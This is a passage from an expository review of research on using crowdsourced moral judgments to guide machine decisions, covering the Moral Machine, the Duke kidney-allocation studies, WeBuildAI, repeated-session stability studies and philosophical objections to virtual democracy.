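The virtual democracy experiment on car crashes has the same problem, because its model learned its weights from the same website. A car that follows the averaged weights would act on even the slightest preference for executives over homeless people, or for women over men, if the two groups were otherwise identical. The model's 98.2% agreement with a simulated election doesn't measure how many voters would have preferred the car to ignore these differences, because the simulated ballots had no such option.

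The kidney study's ranking of patients may be more reliable than its scores. Offering a coin flip as an answer changed no winner in the pilot study, and the matching software needs only the ranking to break ties. But the pilot used different patients and replaced past cancer with dependent children, so it does not directly confirm the original ranking. Even a correct ranking would settle some ties that most respondents might prefer to leave to chance. If a new survey identified patients whom people find hard to choose between, the software could draw lots between them instead.

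None of these experiments involved WeBuildAI's participants, so nobody knows how often they would have declined to choose. The learned models predicted participants' choices between two organisations with an average accuracy of 83%, but a model could score well without showing when the participant saw little difference between them. The charity's dispatcher still makes the final choice, so a person can decide close cases that the kidney software would settle automatically.

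## Repeated surveys and interviews on how stable moral judgments are

Someone who picks one kidney patient on Monday might pick the other on Thursday. A survey that asks each question once cannot detect this, so its designers have to assume that people would give the same answer again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, point out that psychologists expect a questionnaire to pass a test of this consistency, while researchers who collect moral judgments for AI rarely run one. They imagine a doctor who wants hospitals to share resources equally one day and to treat as many patients as possible the next, although nothing relevant has changed, so that nobody could say which policy the doctor really prefers.

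If people's answers change from day to day, a model fitted to one day's answers also fits that day's random variation, and a virtual voter might then represent someone's mood. Pooling many people's answers cancels out some of this variation, but not if one side wavers more than the other. Suppose 55 people in 100 usually choose patient a but choose b 20% of the time, while the other 45 usually choose b but choose a 5% of the time. On an average day, a gets 44 votes from its usual supporters and about two from the others, so it loses with about 46 votes even though most people usually prefer a.

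Members of the group behind the Duke kidney study have since measured response instability, which is how often a person answers the same question differently on another occasion. They have also interviewed people about their reasons.

### The same kidney questions ten times

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another through Prolific, an online research panel. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and judged 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers switched the patients' positions and shuffled the attributes to make the pairs harder to recognise. They analysed only participants who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

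They called a pair controversial if less than 75% of all answers favoured the same patient. In each study, they designed three of the six repeated pairs to divide people. All three divided people in the second study, but only one did in the first. For each of the other two pairs in the first study, about 92% of answers favoured the same patient.

To measure stability, the researchers took the patient that a person chose more often in a pair and calculated how often the person chose that patient:

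| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| First study, controversial pair | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Second study, controversial pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second study, controversial pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Second study, controversial pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |
| Second study, three uncontroversial pairs | over 99% | 99.0% to 99.6% |

Boerstler and colleagues summarise the instability in controversial cases as around 10–18%, although the averages for the four controversial pairs run from 10.3% to 14.2%. Participants also differed widely. In controversial pair 2, one patient would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent, while the other would gain 20 years and had none. Fifteen people chose the same patient every time, but eight chose their usual patient less than 70% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants gave consistent answers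 to all six pairs throughout the study.

The measure slightly overstates how stable people's judgments are, because it counts whichever patient a person chose more often as their usual choice. Someone who answered the same pair 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, not 50%.

Haste does not seem to explain the changes. In all three controversial pairs of the second study, people took longer to give the answer they chose less often, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in pair 2. Leaving out every answer that took less than nine seconds did not make the rest more stable.

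Difficulty is a better explanation. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of attributes to each person's answers and calculated how far apart the two patients' totals were. People changed their answers more often when the totals were close, with a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability in the controversial pairs. Some of this correlation comes from the method itself, because the answers to the repeated pairs also helped determine the weights, and a person who keeps switching on a pair pulls its two totals together.

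People who change their answers about a close pair of patients may be indifferent between them. These participants could not choose a coin flip, so their answers could vary even if their way of deciding was stable. Boerstler and colleagues reply that the patients do care who gets the kidney, so a model should at least identify cases where people are indifferent.

The team also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. This gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each same-person model learned from a single session, while the models of different people learned from all of their sessions. The researchers also simulated a respondent who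 always followed a fixed list of rules, and models trained on that respondent's different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could therefore come from having too few answers to learn from.

### How instability limits a model's accuracy

Suppose that a person gives their less usual answer to a question 15% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two sessions disagree if the person gives the usual answer in one and the less usual answer in the other, which can happen in either order:

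2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255.

A person who gives their usual answer 85% of the time contradicts an earlier answer about a quarter of the time. The best possible model always predicts the usual answer, so it is right 85% of the time. Modeling the person's values more accurately could not raise that figure, because the other 15% of answers depend on something other than the patients' descriptions. A model that repeated the answers from one session would match only 74.5% of the answers in the next.

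Most tests also include easy questions, which raise the ceiling. If people give their less usual answer 1% of the time on two-thirds of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest, the ceiling is

⅔ × 0.99 + ⅓ × 0.85 ≈ 0.94.

A model's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how stable the answers are. WeBuildAI's learned models averaged 83% accuracy. If participants gave their less usual answer to 15% of the test questions, that is close to the 85% maximum a model could be expected to reach, but if their answers never varied, the models got about one real preference in six wrong. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, the models of individual participants averaged 89% accuracy, ranging from 72% to 96%.

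Repeating each question once is enough for a rough estimate of the ceiling. If two sessions disagree in a share D of cases, the rate of less usual answers is

e = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2.

With D = 0.255, this gives 0.15 again. The formula is correct only if everyone wavers equally often. If half of the people never waver and the other half waver 30% of the time, the average rate is still 15%, but two sessions disagree in only 21% of cases and the formula gives 12%. The estimated ceiling would then be slightly too high. With more repeats, researchers could test a model against each person's usual answers, which would remove most of the ceiling.

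Boerstler and colleagues think 80–90% stability is good enough for some purposes, such as predicting whether someone will buy a candy bar or a piece of fruit. But they argue that kidney allocation policy should not rest on studies that never test whether people's answers change.

### A larger study with 404 people

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with more people and looked at how their reasoning changed. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. Only 132 completed all five, and people who stay that long may be more careful than those who drop out.

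The patients had eight attributes, including years of life gained, child dependents, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Each session had 60 pairs. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers varied how hard they were. In the easiest two, seven attributes favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest two, four attributes favoured each patient. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six pairs and was lowest for the easy ones. The researchers again found that people changed their answers more often when the patients were closely matched, this time measuring closeness with weights estimated only from the pairs that did not repeat.

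Their second measure, model stability, compares a person's way of deciding in different sessions. They fitted a linear model to each session's answers, had the models judge 10,000 random pairs, and corrected the agreement for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

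The researchers then divided participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted model | People | Typical change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied more on their most important attribute |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more attributes |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Changed little and kept using many attributes |
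| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Gave attributes very different weights over time |

The shift in weights for the last group is hard to interpret because the researchers add up the changes between consecutive sessions, so the total can only grow, even if the weights fluctuate around a fixed average. Erratic answers would also produce different fitted weights each time. Keswani and colleagues accept that these participants may be changing their priorities or just answering more randomly.

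To test how well early answers predict later ones, the researchers trained a small neural network on one session of each person's answers and tested it on the later sessions. Networks trained on the first session started with an error rate of about 14% for the most stable group and 24% for the least stable. In the least stable group, the error rate also rose as people answered more questions after the training session. This rise was statistically significant for networks trained on the first, third or fourth session, and narrowly missed significance for the second. The error rate rose less in the other groups.

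The team also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. Pooling answers can make an average more stable, but in all four groups GPT-2 predicted individuals less accurately than their own networks did.

### A change of mind or noise

A person who chooses patient A in five sessions and patient B in the next five has a response stability of 50%, as does a person who alternates between the two. The first person may have changed their mind, while the second seems undecided, so researchers need to look at the order of the answers as well as the totals.

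Even a lasting change in someone's answers is ambiguous. Keswani and colleagues discuss participants who came to rely on fewer attributes. These people may have got tired and taken a shortcut, in which case a model should follow their earlier answers, when they were considering more attributes. Or they may have worked out what matters to them by making the choices, in which case their later answers represent them better. When participants described their priorities at the end, people with stable answers tended to rate more attributes as influential than their choices reflected. This is weak evidence for the shortcut explanation, because the groups did not differ clearly in their rankings or written descriptions.

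The participants who kept using many attributes are also hard to interpret. Their views may still be forming, in which case researchers should keep asking them questions. But they may have settled on weighing every case in detail, and a model could then follow their current views while flagging inconsistencies.

Engineers can account for a real change of mind by giving recent answers more weight, and for noise by using methods that tolerate random errors. Either approach could do harm in the wrong case, because the first would treat answers given out of fatigue as better judgments and the second might dismiss a new conviction as a mistake. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell why someone changed from choices alone, even over several sessions, and need to collect people's reasons too. WeBuildAI came close to this when a researcher went through the test questions on which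 participants and their models disagreed.

### Twenty people explain their choices

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about the reasons people give for their moral judgments. Between January and July 2024, the researchers interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. Participants said which attributes should count, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices. The researchers built one pair from attributes the participant had called relevant, giving each patient one advantage. They took the other two from the pairs on which people had often changed their answers in the earlier study. The interviewees also disagreed on these two pairs, splitting 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

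People could value the same attribute for different reasons. Some considered years on the waiting list because they saw them as a sign of urgency, some because they saw them as a measure of suffering, and some because they thought those who had waited longest should go first. Past drinking mattered to some because it might predict how a patient would treat the new kidney, and to others because they thought patients should answer for what they had done.

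Many participants simplified difficult choices between two patients by dropping attributes they considered irrelevant, then ignoring small differences in the rest. One participant treated a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter and chose based on years of life gained. Some participants chose based on the attribute they considered most important, while others gave each patient points and added them up.

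Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments, sometimes because they wanted more information about the patients. One participant had said that expected working hours should not count, then started using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". The interview revealed the participant's reason for the change, whereas a survey would have recorded only a change in the weight of working hours. But interviews may cause some of the changes they record, since asking people for reasons prompts them to think of new ones.

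### What a weighted sum leaves out

The voting paper and WeBuildAI both model a person's judgments as a weighted sum. For kidney patients, part of the sum might be

score = w₁ × number of dependents + w₂ × years waiting + …

Half of the interviewees used thresholds or other rules that this formula cannot represent. Three cared whether a patient had dependents, but not how many. The formula adds w₁ for each dependent, so any single weight will understate the difference between none and one or overstate the difference between one and two.

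For some interviewees, the importance of one attribute also depended on another. Two thought that dependent children mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough that the children probably were too. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other respects.

Some linear models use only the differences between two patients, not each patient's actual values. The interviewers had mentioned that people live five to ten years on dialysis on average, and several participants counted waiting time only once it reached that range. For someone with a threshold of five years, a patient who has waited six years has a stronger claim than one who has waited four, but a wait of three years gives no stronger claim than a wait of one. Both differences are two years, so the model gives them the same weight.

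Researchers can add attributes for such thresholds and combinations, but these varied from person to person, so a correction that suits one person may not suit another. Keswani and colleagues suggest models that apply a person's rules first and use a weighted sum if the rules don't decide the case. They also propose adding short interviews to surveys.

These omissions may not reduce accuracy much. When Boerstler and colleagues added the patients' actual values to a model that used only the differences between patients, it fitted the answers no better, and adding squared terms in WeBuildAI made predictions slightly worse. Keswani and colleagues care about more than prediction because they expect people to trust a system only if it weighs the relevant factors roughly as those people do. A linear model that predicts most of a person's choices can still give the wrong explanation for them, which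 matters if a hospital uses the model's weights to justify a decision to a patient.

The interviews are limited evidence about how people decide. Each participant judged only three pairs, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. When the researchers showed participants descriptions of five decision strategies, many confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

The interviews suggest another explanation for some of the model instability in the larger study. A person who applies a fixed threshold would answer the repeated pairs the same way every time. But most of the other pairs were new in each session, and a linear model, which can only approximate a threshold, could get different weights from different pairs. Some of the 49 people with stable answers and unstable models may have followed a constant rule that the model could not represent.

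### Choosing each question from the earlier answers

A handful of attributes can produce millions of possible pairs, far more than anyone could judge. Active learning reduces the number of questions by choosing each one based on earlier answers. Suppose a person's answers so far suggest that one extra year on the waiting list counts about as much as two extra years of life. A useful next question would ask them to choose between a patient who has waited one year longer and a patient who would gain two more years of life. The current estimate rates these patients equally, so either answer would improve it.

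Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, argue that active learning relies on three assumptions: people's preferences stay the same throughout, the model is of the right kind, and the answers are not too noisy. They violated each assumption in simulations, with 50 artificial respondents per set-up and up to 50 questions each. They compared two active learning methods with random questions by checking how well the learned weights predicted 1,000 new answers.

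To simulate a change of mind, they had respondents switch to new weights partway through. With five attributes, the better method, a Bayesian one, usually overtook random questions again within 10 to 20 questions. With ten attributes and a switch after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did the same as or worse than random questions for the rest of the survey. The old answers no longer described the respondent but still influenced which questions came next.

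Active learning also lost most or all of its advantage when respondents used if-then rules, combined many attributes or relied on facts that the survey left out. People later described roughly these habits in the interviews.

The effect of noise depended on its source. In one version, respondents had fixed weights but sometimes misjudged which patient scored higher, mostly in close cases. The Bayesian method beat random questions even with a lot of this noise. In the other version, respondents drew slightly different weights for every question, and active learning was hardly ever better than random questions.

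Real people's instability could be of either kind, and the repeated surveys don't show which is more common. The difference matters more with active learning, which selects close calls, where Boerstler and colleagues found people least stable. Researchers can't simply avoid those questions, because they are also the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

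Keswani and colleagues suggest several fixes, such as discarding the first few answers, giving recent ones more weight or using a model that allows attributes to interact. Most of these require researchers to know in advance which assumption will fail. Repeating a few questions during the survey would at least show how much a person's answers vary, although it would partly offset the reduction in questions that active learning allows.

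## Arguments over whether public judgments should guide machines

Philosophers have raised most of the objections that better measurement alone cannot settle. If respondents never contradicted themselves and a model predicted their answers perfectly, a machine that followed the model would do what people prefer. But those people might prefer the wrong thing, have answered the wrong question, or be the wrong people to ask.

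### From what people prefer to what is right

The is-ought objection is about the step from what is the case to what ought to be. Applied to surveys, it runs:

1. A survey shows what people prefer.
2. People sometimes prefer what is wrong.
3. So a survey result does not, by itself, show what a machine should do.

*Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars* (Lazar and Klein, 2018) responded to the Moral Machine results on the day they came out. Lazar and Klein point out that the survey's designers left race and nationality out of the dilemmas, rightly in their view, since nobody wants to pander to every prejudice. The designers therefore made a moral judgment before they had any data. Lazar and Klein also argue that a human driver could not justify their actions in a crash by saying that other people share their preferences.

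In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), the Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that policy experts, not a referendum, should settle ethical trade-offs. Experts can still use the public's preferences without treating them as proof of what is right. The preferences can break a tie when experts disagree, and experts who decide to overrule the public will know that they need to explain why.

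Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, doubt that the project's aims are so modest. They quote the voting paper, which shares several authors with the survey and describes a system that "can make credible decisions" in such dilemmas. In that system, no expert reviews the public's answers before the car acts on them. The researchers' reply therefore defends the survey, but defending virtual democracy requires some further reason to trust the voters.

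One possible reason to let public judgments guide machines is that a crowd's combined judgment is likely to be right. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this claim needs a standard for what counts as a better result. The standard can't be the crowd's own opinion, because every crowd would meet it, so it must come from an ethical view that the designers choose in advance. This is a real difficulty, but researchers don't need a complete moral theory to check a crowd's judgment. They could test a method on cases where the right answer is hardly in doubt, then give it some trust in harder ones.

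Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg defend a more careful version of the claim in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They draw on ideal observer theory, which links an act's wrongness to the disapproval of informed, rational and impartial observers. They treat this disapproval as evidence that an act is wrong, not as what makes it wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the kidney study, similarly distinguishes moral beliefs from moral truth in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can artificial intelligence help us be more moral?* He admits there that some of the views people build into a machine today may be mistaken.

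The case for using a vote also depends on the problem it is meant to solve. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, distinguishes moral aggregation, which includes combining different values, from social aggregation, which AI researchers use to manage disagreement between people and uncertainty about what is right. A vote is a natural way to handle disagreement, but it reduces uncertainty only if the voters tend to be right.

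Some choices may have no single right answer. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin, who describes a "gray space" of decisions that are neither wrong nor right. If both options are permissible, following the public does no wrong. The kidney study comes closest to this, since its scores are used only to choose between solutions with equal numbers of transplants. But someone who thinks past drinking should never count against a patient would deny that a tie between a drinker and a non-drinker belongs in the gray space. Public judgments can therefore still serve as evidence and as tie-breakers despite the is-ought objection, but somebody has to defend the limits of that role on other grounds.

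### A rule for every car on the road

Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, endorses the is-ought objection but sees a deeper mistake in the question put to the Moral Machine's visitors. They decide what should happen in one crash, while a program decides what happens in every crash of that kind. Jaques writes that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A policy changes where people can safely go and how they behave, and nobody can see those effects by looking at one crash.

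Jaques argues that if cars always spared a child at the expense of an elderly person, children could run about a supermarket car park without fear while cars swerved into older shoppers, who would in effect lose access to public places. If cars swerve onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, it becomes safer to walk in the road. If they protect only people who cross legally, jaywalking becomes punishable by death, even in places like Manhattan, where people who never jaywalk may be unable to cross.

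Furey and Hill give an example with the same structure. A car that cannot stop must hit one of two vehicles, and only one of the people inside them is wearing a seatbelt. A program that maximises the number of survivors would steer the car towards the person with the seatbelt, and so would penalise people for being careful.

The car park example exaggerates the danger. A rule for unavoidable crashes applies only when a car can't stop, and a car moving at walking pace nearly always can. Older shoppers would face a slightly higher risk, not near-certain death. But the same people would bear that extra risk on every trip, which would be a reason for complaint even if crashes were very rare.

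Awad and colleagues also think that small risks matter, and they use this to answer critics who call the dilemmas far-fetched. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys*, for instance, argues that the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle behind the survey, distracts people from how self-driving cars actually work. Awad and colleagues reply that a car driving between a truck and a cyclist shifts risk from one to the other whenever it adjusts its position. Over millions of miles, such adjustments determine who dies. They compare two imaginary programs:

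| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Both programs save 80 lives. Program A cuts deaths by at least three-quarters in each group, while program B saves nearly all the passengers but only one cyclist. This example is a good answer to the objection that the dilemmas are too rare to matter, but it also supports Jaques, because the unfairness of program B is visible only in the totals. Someone choosing between one passenger and one cyclist would not learn how many of each die now or who benefits from the new cars.

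Answers about certain deaths are also hard to convert into answers about risk, as Awad and colleagues partly concede when they call their data only a starting point. Lazar and Klein imagine a car that must weigh a 10% chance of killing a child against a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. If the pensioner's death counts as 1 and the child's as w, a car that minimises expected harm should protect the child only if

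0.1 × w > 0.5 × 1,

that is, if w is greater than 5. The Moral Machine's figure of 0.49 for age is not a ratio of this kind. The weights in the voting paper don't supply one either, because they reflect how consistently a voter answers, not how strongly the voter feels.

People may also endorse one rule for cars in general but prefer a different one for the car they buy. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier surveys of nearly 2,000 people, in which participants thought a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally but would rather buy one that put its passengers first. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that a fair distribution of risk rules out cars that systematically favour their own occupants over people in other vehicles, whatever customers want.

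Jaques's argument counts against using answers about single cases as policy, but it doesn't show that the public can't judge policies. Jaques ends by asking whether someone could make an equally entertaining game about the larger questions. Such a game would need options that the Moral Machine's pictures leave out, such as guardrails, better crossings and clearer sightlines, with chance perhaps deciding the few remaining cases. It could also use the sort of information that the Duke team's simulations produced. They showed that the new priorities would mostly affect patients in hard-to-match pairs, which respondents could not have learned from comparing two patients at a time.

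### Who gets a say

Anyone who wants a machine to follow society's views must decide whose views to include (which Seth Baum calls the question of standing), how to find out what each person thinks (measurement), and how to combine the results (aggregation). Designers must make all three decisions at the start. They can't settle the first by a vote, because they would already need to have decided who could vote. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

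This defeats one motive for crowdsourcing, the hope that engineers can avoid ethical choices by leaving them to society. It is a weaker objection to the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Baum concedes that consulting society can limit how much designers impose their own views, though he considers this weak support for doing so. Even a limited reduction seems worthwhile, because a designer who chooses the voters usually has less control over the outcome than one who writes the rule.

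Each project drew the line in a different place:

| Project | Whose judgments counted | Who could be affected without a say |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, and the voting paper that reused its data | Visitors to a website | Road users who never visited it |
| Duke kidney study | Paid online respondents | Patients and donors, unless they happened to take the survey |
| WeBuildAI | The charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations | The people who eat the food |

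It is hard to include everyone affected by a machine's decisions. The Moral Machine's strongest result was a preference for sparing humans over pets, but it surveyed only humans. Baum takes seriously the standing of animals and of future generations, on whose behalf living people would have to answer. He notes that a rule excluding children under 15 would leave out about a quarter of humanity. The problem also arises in ordinary driving. One study that Baum cites found that a self-driving car's energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on its programming. A car that learned from its passengers might drive fast to save them time, and people outside it would have no say in the resulting pollution.

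People can have standing for reasons other than being affected, and being affected can make them worse judges. A patient waiting for a kidney has a strong personal interest in who comes first, so strangers may be more impartial. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that the public pays for public hospitals, so it has some right to have its values represented there. The Duke team's respondents were a reasonable starting point for representing public values, though a representative sample would have been better. WeBuildAI comes closer to giving affected people a say, although it didn't include clients and staff had more power than other participants. Neither principle supports relying on people who happened to find a website, as the Moral Machine did.

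The choice of measurement can change the result just as much. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car based on how she drives would speed, while one based on how she says she ought to drive would save energy, and either could be said to follow her true views. In a real case, the priorities of F3, the staff member at the food charity, changed with the way researchers asked about them.

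These decisions also create opportunities for manipulation. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers extreme cases in which people change the make-up of society through fertility policy or even genocide. Designers would need ethical principles to tell acceptable from unacceptable influence, and they could not get those principles simply by asking the public whose values were being manipulated.

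### Prejudiced and uninformed answers

The Moral Machine gave visitors little information about the people in a dilemma beyond features such as age, sex, fitness or job. Jaques argues that asking people to choose between a large woman and a fit man, with no other information, invites them to express their biases and suggests that fitness matters. The labels are also crude, since "criminal" covers both a person convicted of using marijuana and a neo-Nazi mass shooter. In experiments by Bigman and Gray, most people chose equal treatment when they could, which suggests that the format accounts for part of the problem.

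The Duke team's remedy is to ask people which attributes should count before learning weights for them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a fuller version of this process than the original study used. Researchers edit the public's suggestions, add attributes proposed by ethicists, and show the list to new respondents. They then sort the attributes by whether people consider them relevant, irrelevant or controversial. In preliminary surveys, the vast majority of respondents ruled out race, religion, politics, gender, sexual orientation, wealth and dependence on government aid as grounds for choosing a patient. Mental health, criminal records and dependents were controversial.

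This method holds people to standards that they accept. Someone who thinks race should not matter has little reason to object if researchers hide patients' race. But it can't remove a prejudice that most respondents endorse, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that no survey can show which attributes should count. The book *Moral AI* (2024), by Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer, also discusses this issue. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Getting to Moral AI*, the book's list of problems with teaching a machine purely from examples includes what to do if some people find others' moral views reprehensible. It recommends combining examples with principles, as the kidney study did.

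Another limit is that an accepted attribute can stand in for a rejected one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example of post codes, which correlate with race and wealth. Health could have the same effect. Suppose, to invent a case, that 80% of rich patients and 50% of poor ones have no other major health problem. The software gives a kidney to the healthier of two patients and tosses a coin if their health is the same. When a rich patient competes with a poor one,

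- the rich patient is healthier in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of cases
- the poor patient is healthier in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases
- the coin decides the other 50%.

The rich patient gets the kidney in 40 + 25 = 65% of cases, although the software has no information about wealth.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest detecting indirect bias by comparing, for example, a black patient's chance of getting a kidney with a white patient's, "other features being equal". Researchers would need to record race for this check, even though the rule must not use it. But in the invented case, a similar check for wealth would find no gap if health were held equal, because rich and poor patients with the same health have the same chance. The gap appears only when health is allowed to differ. Someone must then decide whether worse health is a fair reason to lose the kidney or a disadvantage that the rule should not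 add to. The list of accepted attributes can't settle this, because it includes health.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose correcting for ignorance by predicting what people would say if they knew more. They take the idea from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they were better informed about it. Researchers could give groups of respondents different amounts of information about the patients and measure how their choices change. They could look for confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine attributes and checking whether the weight respondents give each attribute shifts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that a shift might have another cause, since an attribute can really matter more in one context than another. They also admit that they have not tested all these suggestions.

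Baum doubts that more thought always improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out. Designers would also have to decide whether to predict what people would think after reflecting alone or after talking with others, and the two might give different results. Lin is more hopeful, and guesses in Scientific American that most Moral Machine respondents might agree with Germany's experts if they had time to reflect. Researchers could test this by giving people time and information and then asking them again, instead of predicting their answers.

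The best reply to the charge of prejudice is that human decision-makers have the same faults. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. and, half asleep, had only a few minutes to choose a recipient, too little time to read the patients' charts. Hospital ethics committees have more time, but they can fall into groupthink or listen to some members more than others. A model of the surgeon's own considered judgments could warn her when her choice at 3 a.m. departs from them. This supports using the model as a second opinion more than it supports letting a system act alone, because then nobody has a chance to notice an unfair proxy.

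### Whether a predicted vote has authority

People often accept an election result they dislike because they had a vote. Virtual democracy seems to offer a similar reason to accept decisions, since everyone whose judgments are modeled has some influence on each one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call their method "Artificial Improved Democracy" because it would correct for voters' ignorance, confusion and bias.

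Critics reply that even a perfect prediction of people's votes would lack part of what makes an election legitimate. Lazar and Klein say that democratic decisions involve citizens participating, debating and justifying their views to each other. A survey doesn't record why people chose as they did, so the losing side has no reasons to consider or dispute.

Defenders can point out that a real vote is often impossible. Freedman and colleagues mention emergencies, problems too complex for people to solve, and decisions that are too small to ask people about individually but matter greatly together, such as which advertisements to show online. In such cases, the alternative to predicted votes is usually a rule that a company or committee wrote, perhaps without explaining it. A model of what the affected people think could be better than such a rule.

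It would still matter whether people had agreed to let a model represent them. Baum compares some forms of indirect measurement to proxy voting, in which someone who can't attend a meeting gives their vote to a trusted associate. The associate has authority because the absent person chose them, and knowing that person's opinions well would not be enough. WeBuildAI's participants made a similar choice when they picked the model that would represent them. The 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors in the voting paper only clicked through dilemmas on a website. Even WeBuildAI kept using the models of eight people who dropped out before they finished choosing how the system should represent them.

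A model might help people give reasons for a decision, since it can display its weights. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to Use AI Ethically for Ethical Decision-Making*, think that a proposed system for medical ethics could make decisions more transparent as an aid to human decision-makers, but that a machine cannot itself justify a decision to a patient. Combining voters' models adds a difficulty, because an average of many voters' weights may match nobody's view, so there may be no voter who could explain it. A doctor or official who adopts the recommendation can give reasons for doing so, but then the decision rests on those reasons as well as on the predicted votes.

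Asking people to approve models of their own moral judgment would strengthen their consent, but seeing a prediction can change their opinions. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked people 14 questions, then gave them a random assessment of their morality that they believed came from an AI or from expert psychologists. Participants told by the "AI" that they would care more about life expectancy went on to favour kidney patients who could expect to live longer. The effect was even stronger when the assessment supposedly came from psychologists. People who approve a model may therefore be adopting its predictions instead of confirming that they are accurate. The surgeon consulting such a model at 3 a.m. could be just as suggestible.

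If the model is accurate, a predicted vote is good evidence of what people would choose, but it doesn't have the authority of a real vote. It could gain some authority if people knowingly appointed their models, could correct or withdraw them, and could complain to someone about the results. WeBuildAI met some of these conditions, largely because its participants spent hours with the researchers before any model voted for them. The Moral Machine visitors whose clicks trained the car-crash model had no comparable role.
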